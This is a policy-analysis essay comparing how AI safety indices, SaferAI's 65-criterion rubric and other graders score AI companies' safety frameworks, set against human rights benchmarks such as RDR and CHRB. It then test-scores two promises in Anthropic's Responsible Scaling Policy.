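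Rounding down also makes letter grades a poor guide to change. OpenAI scored 2.28, just below the 2.3 needed for a C+. The scorecard gives it a C and marks this as a fall from its C+ in December 2025, but elsewhere the same report gives it a C+. The online version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a coarser scale of five whole letters, from 4 for A to 0 for F, with no C+.

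The institute kept 35 indicators from the December edition and added two to the current harms domain, one on how companies respond to serious safety incidents and one on military use of their AI. It also added Mistral to the list of companies and Robert Trager, an Oxford specialist in AI governance, to the panel.

xAI's overall grade fell from D to F between these editions. Its F on current harms partly reflects reports that people used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of children, which is the kind of incident that one of the new indicators covers. RDR would handle a change like this by removing the new questions and comparing the rest. The institute can't do that because reviewers never graded the questions separately. The fall could reflect xAI's conduct, the new indicators, the new reviewer or some combination.

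### How silence counts

The institute also sent companies a 35-question survey on topics they rarely disclose information about, such as whistleblowing, outside testing and internal use of models before release. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. It was the first time since the index began that xAI had not replied.

Failing to answer the survey counts against a company because answering is one of the ten indicators on information sharing, though each reviewer decides how much weight to give it. Not answering also leaves gaps in the evidence for other domains. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy, but reviewers could also consider details that Meta and Google DeepMind gave in the survey or in related documents. The institute publishes the answers in full, much as the transparency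 index publishes companies' reports.

RDR's researchers must score missing information as zero, but the institute has no equivalent rule. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral all got an F for governance. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate" for these companies, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. The lack of reported retaliation is weak evidence of good practice, because a company with no reporting channel will probably generate few reports.

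The institute tries to stop reviewers from misreading silence by Chinese companies. Its sheets explain which Chinese laws, standards and drafts apply to each domain, since a company that answers to regulators may see less need to publish voluntary promises. RDR refused to adjust its standard for national law, while the institute lets reviewers make that adjustment. The institute's report attributes the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own leadership on safety.

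Companies have less chance to correct errors than under RDR or the CHRB. The institute's method has four steps: choosing indicators, choosing companies, collecting evidence and grading. No step includes showing a company its draft grade, though the institute publishes an address for corrections.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

SaferAI, a French non-profit that studies AI risk management, supplied the institute with the four indicators in the safety frameworks domain and the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings, but the panel did its own scoring. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used a far more detailed rubric, scoring the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking.

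The criteria cover four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One criterion is whether the company states the most risk it will accept in each area, for example as economic damage for cyberattacks and a number of deaths for biological weapons. None of the 12 scored as much as 25% on defining its risk tolerance, because most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them.

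Each criterion receives a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A criterion that a company "partially addressed" earns 25% and one it "moderately addressed" earns 50%, though Stelling and colleagues admit that the boundary between the two is not always sharp. Their descriptions of the higher scores refer to "mastery" and to how thorough the implementation appears, which a scorer can't judge from the frameworks alone. The researchers read only the frameworks and say that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are.

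Firm wording such as "we will" scores higher than discretionary wording such as "we may consider". The CHRB similarly rejects "strives to". SaferAI can apply a smaller penalty because its scale has more steps. When xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments in August 2025, the researchers lowered its scores on outside testing, escalation and information sharing. They also lowered Google DeepMind's scores after it changed a promise that its safety arguments "will be updated" to "may be updated if deemed necessary".

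Companies have a legal reason to prefer the looser wording, because a framework full of "may" is harder to violate. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation.

For some criteria, a company can earn full marks in more than one way. For example, it can evaluate its models rigorously itself or have outsiders do so. This works like the capitalised OR in the old CHRB rules.

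One researcher did the first scoring for three of the dimensions, and another scored governance. Two others then checked every score for consistency across companies, a step similar to RDR's horizontal review. The team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. But because only one person initially scored each criterion, there are no pairs of independent scores from which to calculate agreement.

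Even small disagreements over scores could change the order of the top companies. If all 65 criteria counted equally, changing one score from 25% to 50% would move a company's total by 25 ÷ 65, or about 0.4 points. Anthropic scored 34% and OpenAI 33%, so three such changes could reverse their order. Closing the gap between Anthropic and Cohere, which came last with 8%, would take dozens.

The researchers publish a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees can see what to dispute. They also calculate that a company matching the best existing framework on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. This helps show whether low scores reflect unambitious companies or an unrealistic standard, though some of the best provisions came from smaller developers that may face less pressure to carry them out.

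SaferAI also helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%. A scorer who drafts a framework knows which phrases will earn credit. Stelling and colleagues disclose SaferAI's help, and readers can check G42's scores, but RDR avoids such doubts by not writing policies for the companies it ranks.

SaferAI's rating method has changed a good deal since 2024. An early version, described in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, ran from 0 to 5, and scores above 4 counted as strong. The first edition drew on research papers and the documents companies publish with their models, as well as on their frameworks. SaferAI later assessed only the frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and so had more chances to earn points. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported that by July 2025 SaferAI was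 using 65 criteria and percentages. Stelling and colleagues now intend to keep the method fixed so they can track each company as its framework changes.

### A rubric for expert graders

An earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), falls between the panel and the checklist. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung wrote it when only four companies had published frameworks. It proposes grading frameworks on seven criteria, which have 21 indicators in total, with six possible grades from A to F for each criterion.

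| Category | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility, robustness |
| Adherence | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment |
| Assurance | Transparency, external scrutiny |

A reader can't fully judge most of these criteria from the framework alone. Empowerment, for example, covers whether the staff who carry out the framework have enough time, money and independence from the product team. The researchers therefore suggested three ways to use the rubric. In a survey, ideally more than 20 experts would grade a framework separately. In a Delphi study, they would also read each other's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and revise their grades. In an audit, experts would interview staff and see confidential documents. An audit would give the best evidence, but it requires the company's cooperation, and outsiders could not check the result.

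The AI Safety Index resembles the survey but has a smaller panel and less detailed reporting. Alaga and colleagues suggested that a written report on such a survey could include both the average and the variance of the grades for each criterion. The institute could do this without identifying any reviewer.

The rubric's sample grades are for five invented frameworks. Its creators warned that graders might disagree about abstract criteria, that few people have the expertise to use it, and that the middle grades would be hard to tell apart. They did not recommend a single overall grade, because excellent governance should not make up for a framework's failure to keep people safe.

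For anyone who wants a total, they suggest multiplying the category scores instead of adding them. A framework that scored 4, 4 and 0 out of 4 would average 2.7, but its product would be zero. Their formula also multiplies each category score by a weight, which doesn't work as intended because doubling the weight on effectiveness would double every framework's total and leave the ranking unchanged. The weights would have to be exponents to make one category matter more.

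### Checking promises to the White House

Companies write their own safety frameworks, but in 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed the same eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as testing models, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. It uses only what each company had published by the end of 2024, which the researchers found by hand and with an AI search tool.

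Each indicator is a verbatim excerpt from the commitments, so a company that signed them can't easily object to the standard. But the indicators are also as vague as the commitments. One is whether the company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and another is whether it advances AI safety research. The researchers wrote more specific criteria during scoring because the scorers disagreed.

The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, equivalent to 25 of 30 indicators. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Some of those zeros are weak evidence of poor security, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to describe its defences against thieves. Other zeros belong to companies that mostly do not develop models. RDR would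 have marked some of these questions "not applicable", but this study gave every company a 0 or a 1 on every indicator. Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend that governments address each commitment to the companies it fits and require published evidence that they have kept it.

### What the graders borrowed

Only one link to the human rights benchmarks is easy to document, and it is weak. Wang and colleagues, two of whom led the Foundation Model Transparency Index, say it inspired their method, and it cites RDR's index. This connects their study to RDR indirectly, but does not show that they took any particular rule from RDR.

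The Future of Life Institute credits SaferAI, the trackers AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, an OECD report and the Foundation Model Transparency Index in its discussion of related work, but names no human rights benchmark there, in its limitations or in its bibliography. Alaga and colleagues cite none either. They relate their three categories to the outcomes that companies promised at the Seoul summit. Stelling and colleagues trace their criteria to other high-risk industries, and their review of earlier assessments covers only work on AI.

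SaferAI's methods still closely resemble those of RDR and the CHRB. SaferAI checks scores for consistency across companies, gives partial credit, marks down hedged promises and publishes its reasons, and at least one of the two benchmarks does each of these things. Careful graders may well arrive at these practices independently, because anyone who scores 12 documents soon notices that they treated the first and the last differently.

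| Project | Unit scored | Scale | Evidence admitted | Company feedback | Revision record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDR | A company and its services, on each element | 0, 50 or 100 | Public company documents | Companies comment on draft scores | Published drafts; re-scored some old answers; compares editions on shared questions |
| CHRB | A company, on each element | 0 or 1 | Public company documents; outside sources for serious allegations, which the 2026 edition left out | Companies comment on drafts and can appeal | Published each method; compared 96 shared elements across editions |
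| AI Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) | A company, on each of six domains | A+ to F | Public documents, news reports, benchmark results, survey answers | Survey before grading; contact address for corrections | Names new indicators; shows the previous letter grade |
| SaferAI (Stelling and colleagues) | A safety framework, on each of 65 criteria | Seven steps from 0 to 100% | The framework only | No stage in the published method | Changed its scale and evidence after 2024; re-scores revised frameworks |
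| Rubric (Alaga and colleagues) | A safety framework, on each of seven criteria | A to F | Public documents, or confidential ones in an audit | Only through an audit | One version |

The graders of AI companies lag the older projects most on company feedback. Companies found gaps in the searches of all three older projects, so the institute and SaferAI probably missed something too. SaferAI is less likely to have done so because it reads only one document for each company.

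### Expert judgement or fixed elements

It is hard to distinguish a good rule from a bad one with a checklist. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company could score well for defining a danger threshold but set it too high to catch a dangerous model before release. An expert who reads the threshold can mark it down. Such judgment matters more for AI safety than for the subjects RDR covers, because safety graders have no equivalent of the UN Guiding Principles. Alaga and colleagues raise the possibility that the ideal framework would forbid training frontier models until someone could formally verify their safety, a requirement that a checklist based on current practice would never include.

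Experts can also compare what a company says with what it does. The institute's reviewers found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but lowered its grade because Meta had enforced an agreement that barred criticism of the company. RDR would have scored only the policy. An expert panel also doesn't need proxy scores like the CHRB's, and companies have no list of approved phrases to copy.

But the grades also reflect reviewers' judgements on open research questions. One reviewer argued that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, is inadequate as a main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention". Another was also sceptical about relying on alignment, which means training a model to pursue the goals its developers intend. Many researchers would dispute both views, and a company that relied on either approach could lose marks for it. The information sharing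 domain also includes an indicator on whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, although a company can have excellent safety practices and oppose that ban.

Apart from the transparency index's agreement rates, there is little evidence on how closely graders agree. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026), a related study, had three people rate how closely pairs of AI safety documents matched on particular activities. One activity got 3, 2 and 2, and another got 5, 4 and 3. The researchers call this high agreement, though one point is a fifth of the five-point scale. Language models' ratings differed from the human ratings by one to two points on average, so replacing the experts with a model would have made the scores worse. Neither the institute nor SaferAI publishes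 a comparable figure for its scorers.

The institute and SaferAI grade the same subject in these two ways, so their results can be roughly compared. Both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second. SaferAI placed Meta a point above Google DeepMind, while the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C for its framework and Meta a C-. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to the broader evidence that other graders use, such as safety research, but the panel's grades for this domain were supposed to be about the frameworks. The two graders' scores differ much more than their rankings. Anthropic's framework earned a B- from the panel and 34% from SaferAI, where full marks represent the standards of industries with decades of practice.

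The companies had also revised their frameworks between the two assessments. SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, while the panel read version 3.2, which no longer included a promise to pause development unilaterally. That change should have lowered the panel's grade, so it can't explain why the panel was more generous. Revisions may explain part of the disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind, which had both published new versions. To find out how much of the disagreement comes from the grading method, the panel would have to grade the versions that SaferAI scored.

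## Applying the benchmarks' rules to an AI safety framework

The Future of Life Institute's grade for Anthropic's safety framework and SaferAI's score don't show which of the company's promises are firm and which leave it free to do as it likes. RDR and the CHRB score one statement at a time, so a scorer can apply their rules to single passages of the framework.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, suits this test because it contains a vague promise and a precise one about similar events. Both promises concern models that are good enough at AI research to speed up AI development. Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it crosses a threshold for automated research. Its models would cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if Anthropic observed or expected AI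 progress at double the normal rate and automation plausibly accounted for much of the increase.

### Two promises in one policy

The delay promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and would "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this". The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

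The 30-day promise applies to models that Anthropic uses internally. The company promises to publish an analysis of such a model "within 30 days of determining" that it poses significantly greater risks, from automated research or from the model working against its operators, than any model the company has publicly analysed.

An RDR-style indicator would measure how clearly a company has committed to delaying a model or to publishing an analysis of it, without accounting for the fact that delay would protect people far more. It might read: "The company should clearly disclose what it will do when a model becomes more dangerous." The table scores both promises on six elements. The CHRB columns show a strict scorer's answers.

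| Element | Delay promise, RDR | Delay promise, CHRB | 30-day promise, RDR | 30-day promise, CHRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the company clearly disclose what triggers the promise? | Partial: 50 | 0 | Partial: 50 | 0 |
| 2. Does it commit to a specific action? | Partial: 50 | 0 | Yes: 100 | 1 |
| 3. Does it clearly disclose a deadline for the action? | No: 0 | 0 | Yes: 100 | 1 |
| 4. Does it clearly disclose who decides that the trigger has occurred? | Partial: 50 | 0 | Partial: 50 | 0 |
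| 5. Does it clearly disclose the exceptions? | Yes: 100 | 1 | No disclosure found: 0 | 0 |
| 6. Does it commit to publishing changes to the promise before they take effect? | Partial: 50 | 0 | Partial: 50 | 0 |
| Score out of 100 | 50 | 17 | 58 | 33 |

Both triggers are partly clear. Anthropic defines its research threshold at length, but it alone judges whether the evidence about competitors is "clear" and whether one model's risks "significantly exceed" another's. OpenAI is more exact about Critical, its highest danger level for cyberattacks. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach this level by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. "Many" is loose, but a security expert could test a model against the rest of the definition,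 so a scorer might reasonably answer "yes".

The action in the delay promise would pass the CHRB's wording test because "will delay" is a firm verb. But "as needed" lets Anthropic decide how long a delay lasts and what it covers. The CHRB's list of unacceptable phrases would miss this weakness because it deals mostly with verbs.

Element 4, on who decides, is harder to score. The policy has a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out, approve development decisions and make judgement calls on interpretation. But Anthropic doesn't specify who determines that its rivals are behind or that a model is significantly riskier. A generous scorer would count the officer's general powers as enough. Even a "yes" would show little about independence, because a company could earn full credit by naming one of its own managers. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*,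 a critique of that company's latest framework, objects that it relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect. Same-day publication gives no warning, so element 6 gets "partial" for both promises.

The precise promise scores only 8 points higher than the vague one on RDR's scale, but it gets twice the vague one's score under strict CHRB scoring. A lenient CHRB scorer, who treated every "partial" as met, would give both promises 83. The strict and lenient scores for the 30-day promise differ by 50 points, so binary scoring would need much narrower elements to suit this kind of text. Element 1, for example, could be split into one element for naming a capability and another for naming a test that would detect it.

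A longer indicator would also need an element on how the company will know that its action worked, because a developer can promise a specific safeguard and later declare it adequate on thin evidence. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment".

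### Silence and escape clauses

Element 5 produces the oddest result in the table. The delay promise earns full credit for exceptions because Anthropic states that it can drop the promise if it no longer believes it has a lead. The 30-day promise earns nothing because it has no exceptions, so Anthropic could raise its score by adding one.

RDR's rule on silence causes this. The rule makes sense for retention periods, because every company keeps data for some time. But a promise can have no exceptions, and that is the strongest kind of promise. An index of safety frameworks should therefore give full credit for silence about exceptions, provided that the company has committed to a specific action. Without that condition, a company that promised nothing would earn points for listing no exceptions. Silence about the trigger, the action, the deadline, who decides or notice of changes should still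 earn nothing. If a company later relies on an exception it never published, the scorers should record a broken promise.

RDR gives credit for frankness, which would include publishing an escape clause. But if an exception depends only on what the company believes, outsiders can't tell whether it applies. A scoring rule could give credit only for exceptions that outsiders can check, such as those triggered by a court order or a competitor's public release of a comparable model. An exception that fails this test should also limit the action element to "partial" on RDR's scale and to 0 on the CHRB's.

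Some of Anthropic's other wording falls in between. When Anthropic describes its safeguards in one of its regular risk reports, it promises to keep to that description or to report noteworthy deviations, generally in a later report. This resembles the "comply or explain" rules in corporate governance. A scorer could give partial credit because Anthropic can depart from its description but has to tell the public. By contrast, if a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises only "a significant effort" to match it, which is close to the "strives to ensure" wording that the CHRB rejects.

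Any company can also escape its framework's commitments by rewriting them. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, points out that the company could always revise its policy, even when readers took it as binding. Deducting points for this would lower every company's score equally. Element 6 is a better place to address it, because companies differ in how much warning they give before a revision.

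With both new rules in place, the scores separate clearly.

| Rules | Delay promise | 30-day promise |
|---|---|---|
| RDR's scale, existing rules | 50 | 58 |
| RDR's scale, with the two added rules | 33 | 75 |
| CHRB's scale, strict, existing rules | 17 | 33 |
| CHRB's scale, strict, with the two added rules | 0 | 50 |

Rules written with two passages in mind will handle those two well, so a new index would have to pilot the rules on other companies' promises before using them in a ranking, as RDR did with its 2020 indicators.

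### Information that is dangerous to publish

A company can publish the six elements above, such as a trigger, a deadline and a responsible person, without helping anyone do harm. Some other possible indicators would require riskier disclosures. Detailed tests of whether a model helps with biological weapons might give useful hints to someone trying to make one, and a full list of the developer's security measures would help a thief.

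RDR gives credit for describing an assessment without publishing its findings. Under that rule, a developer could get full marks while withholding evidence that a model is near a threshold. For example, the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report stated that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, which is the threshold. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also read the private version. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's own figures. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it how close the factor was to the threshold.

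Outside review is the best available way to check claims that rest on confidential information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. The public therefore learned of the disagreement without seeing the confidential figures behind it.

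RDR's practice of crediting outside checks would help, but it needs changing because a check's value depends on its terms. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The company's officers, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, decide whether a report meets those conditions. The trust can also request a review in other cases. A scoring element could give full credit only where the company must commission reviews at set intervals and the reviewer may disclose every redaction.

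Scorers should also look at why a company withholds something. Anthropic allows redactions to protect public safety, privacy and trade secrets, and to meet legal duties. Zinner quotes its explanation that some redactions removed information that could "accelerate other AI developers", which mixes safety with commercial interest. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly, though often in very general terms. That deserves some credit, since readers can at least see that something is missing.

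### Few developers and frequent rewrites

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies. That is enough for a ranking, since RDR scores 12 telecommunications companies and 14 platforms. The main drawback of having so few companies is that averages are unreliable, because one company joining or leaving can move them by several points. Each company's scores on individual elements are still useful.

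Frequent policy changes are a bigger problem. METR's list refers to version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced five times between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* lists four versions of the company's framework in 23 months. RDR left three years between its last two platform rankings. A score from a single cutoff date could therefore be out of date before most people read it.

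The fixed cutoff therefore fails, at least on its own, but RDR's practice of re-scoring between editions would work well for AI safety frameworks. Scoring 12 frameworks on six elements takes 72 answers, and only those affected by a revision need rechecking. Anthropic makes this easier than most companies do, since it publishes a log of changes and, for most versions, a marked-up copy. An index could keep a dated score for every version and publish a comparison of all the companies once or twice a year.

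Re-scoring would still miss some changes. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified its research threshold. Under the new wording, its models have not crossed the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Element 1 was "partial" before the change and would still be "partial" after it, so the total score would stay the same. Anthropic said it wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement and has found this difficult to define. That may well be right, but readers should know about the change. Scorers should list every change to a trigger beside the score, as Climate Action 100+ allows notes beside its assessments.

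Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes Mistral's complaint that the AI Safety Index penalises developers who publish their models' weights, since their customers decide which safety controls to build in. Mistral has a point about controls after release, because a developer can't withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. But the developer can decide not to release a model, so every element above applies before release. Scorers should use RDR's "not applicable" only for actions that are impossible for a given kind of developer.

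### Promises about events that have not happened

The CHRB can require a company to give a recent example of how it dealt with a problem. Most promises in AI safety frameworks take effect only after a model reaches a level of danger that no earlier model had reached, so for years companies had no examples to give.

The CHRB's proxy score, which fills such a gap with the company's average on everything else, would also be too generous here. RDR's "not applicable" works better. Under it, scorers would grade the wording of the promise from the start and leave the company's response out of the average until the trigger occurs.

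The objection began to go out of date in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It had come to this conclusion the night before. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring for risky actions in everything the model did as an agent. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the rating and said Astra was the first model the company had placed at this level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused some training, including training related to Astra, after an earlier security incident involving Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

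A scorer could grade this response much as the CHRB grades a reply to a serious allegation. OpenAI would score well for going public within a day and for describing its actions. It would score lower on detail because its announcement did not identify the paused activities, so outsiders couldn't check how much work had stopped.

Eleven days after the announcement, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its framework. The company may have learned something, and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. But a company that rewrites its rules just after they first take effect could also make its own response look better. Scorers should therefore file dated copies of policies, as RDR does, and judge a response against the version in force on the day of the trigger.

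Anthropic's threshold for automated research raised a different difficulty. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the threshold. The next day, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner explains that both can be true, since the assessment is about a single model and the prospectus is about the direction of the company's research.

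Readers therefore can't tell whether either of Anthropic's two promises now applies. The delay promise covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop", but Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it means or when it expects them. The 30-day promise covers models already in internal use, but the filing is based on expectations. If anything, a score of "partial" for the triggers seems generous.

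Zinner also found no separate announcement on Anthropic's policy page or in its newsroom. RDR's definition of clear disclosure would help, because it requires material that users can easily find. Most people who follow a company's safety policy would look on the policy's own page, not in a prospectus. An element could cover whether the company promises to announce on that page, within a stated number of days, that a model has crossed a threshold.

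### Long documents and cautious lawyers

Strict scoring could reward companies for writing more, which is partly why SaferAI scores only their safety frameworks. Even when only one document is scored, a large company can pay someone to add the phrases that earn points.

The six elements do not require much text. An invented company could meet all of them in one paragraph:

> If our safety officer finds that a model has failed either test listed below, we will stop training it within two days. We will resume only after an outside reviewer publishes its agreement that the model is safe. The only exception is a court order. We will publish any change to this paragraph 30 days before it takes effect.

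Spreading promises over several documents is a bigger risk than having a long policy. Anthropic has its policy, risk reports, separate documents for legal compliance and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as "not hard commitments". A company could earn credit for a firm promise in one document and withdraw the promise in another. RDR's preference for a single, easily found policy helps, though scorers would also have to check the other documents for exceptions.

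A more serious worry is that companies will avoid precise promises because they are easier to break. Anthropic once promised to evaluate its models every three months. Anthropic (2026) discloses, in an entry from October 2024, that it had finished one round three days late. The company extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work and concluded that its policies needed "more flexibility". Under RDR's rules, the longer interval would not have lowered its score, since a deadline of six months is as clear as one of three. Replacing the deadline with "regularly" would have lowered it. This seems about right, although it also shows that the elements measure how exact a promise is, not how demanding it is.

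Companies have also withdrawn larger promises. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. That commitment would probably earn "yes" on element 2, where the current promise to delay earns "partial". Axios reports that, according to the Future of Life Institute's reviewers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped similar promises.

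Competition probably explains this better than fear of a low score. Anthropic's stated reason is that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An index can't remove that pressure, but it can lower a company's score for withdrawing a promise. With the two added rules, it gives 0 for silence, 33 for the delay promise and 75 for the 30-day promise, so a company never gets its best score by saying nothing. To avoid punishing honesty, scorers should leave the score for a promise unchanged when a company admits a minor breach, and record the breach separately. Neither RDR nor the CHRB has a rule like this.

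### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026 and imposes the clearest legal duty to publish a framework. It covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models are trained with the most computing power. They must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. They may redact trade secrets and information that would endanger public safety if published, but must describe what they left out and why, as far as they safely can. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which it amended to take effect at the start of 2027.

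The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to write a framework and give it to the EU's AI Office, but they need to publish only a summary, and only if doing so helps to reduce the risks. OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework remained the basis of its approach.

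Once a law requires a document, scorers should stop giving companies points for having it. An element on whether a developer has published a framework would now give a point to every company that California covers, and the companies without the point would mostly be small or foreign. The points should go to what the law leaves open, such as deadlines, named decision-makers and narrow exceptions. For example, California allows a company to publish a change up to 30 days after making it, which would earn nothing on element 6. Anthropic's promise to publish changes on or before the day it makes them earns "partial", and a company that gave a month's warning would earn "yes". The law also affects whether a promise can be enforced, because California can fine a company for breaking the framework it publishes under the act but not for breaking a voluntary pledge. Scorers should therefore record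 which document contains each promise. Otherwise, a company could put its ambitious wording in the voluntary document and its cautious wording in the one that regulators enforce.

The legal minimum may change again. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would add testing, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, had criticised an earlier draft bill leaked from Anthropic because it would have overridden a lot of state law. If Congress replaced California's law with a weaker federal one, an index tied to the legal minimum would have to lower its standard too. An index that followed RDR in not grading companies against national law would avoid this. Its elements would stay the same, and a separate column could show which of them the law currently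 requires.
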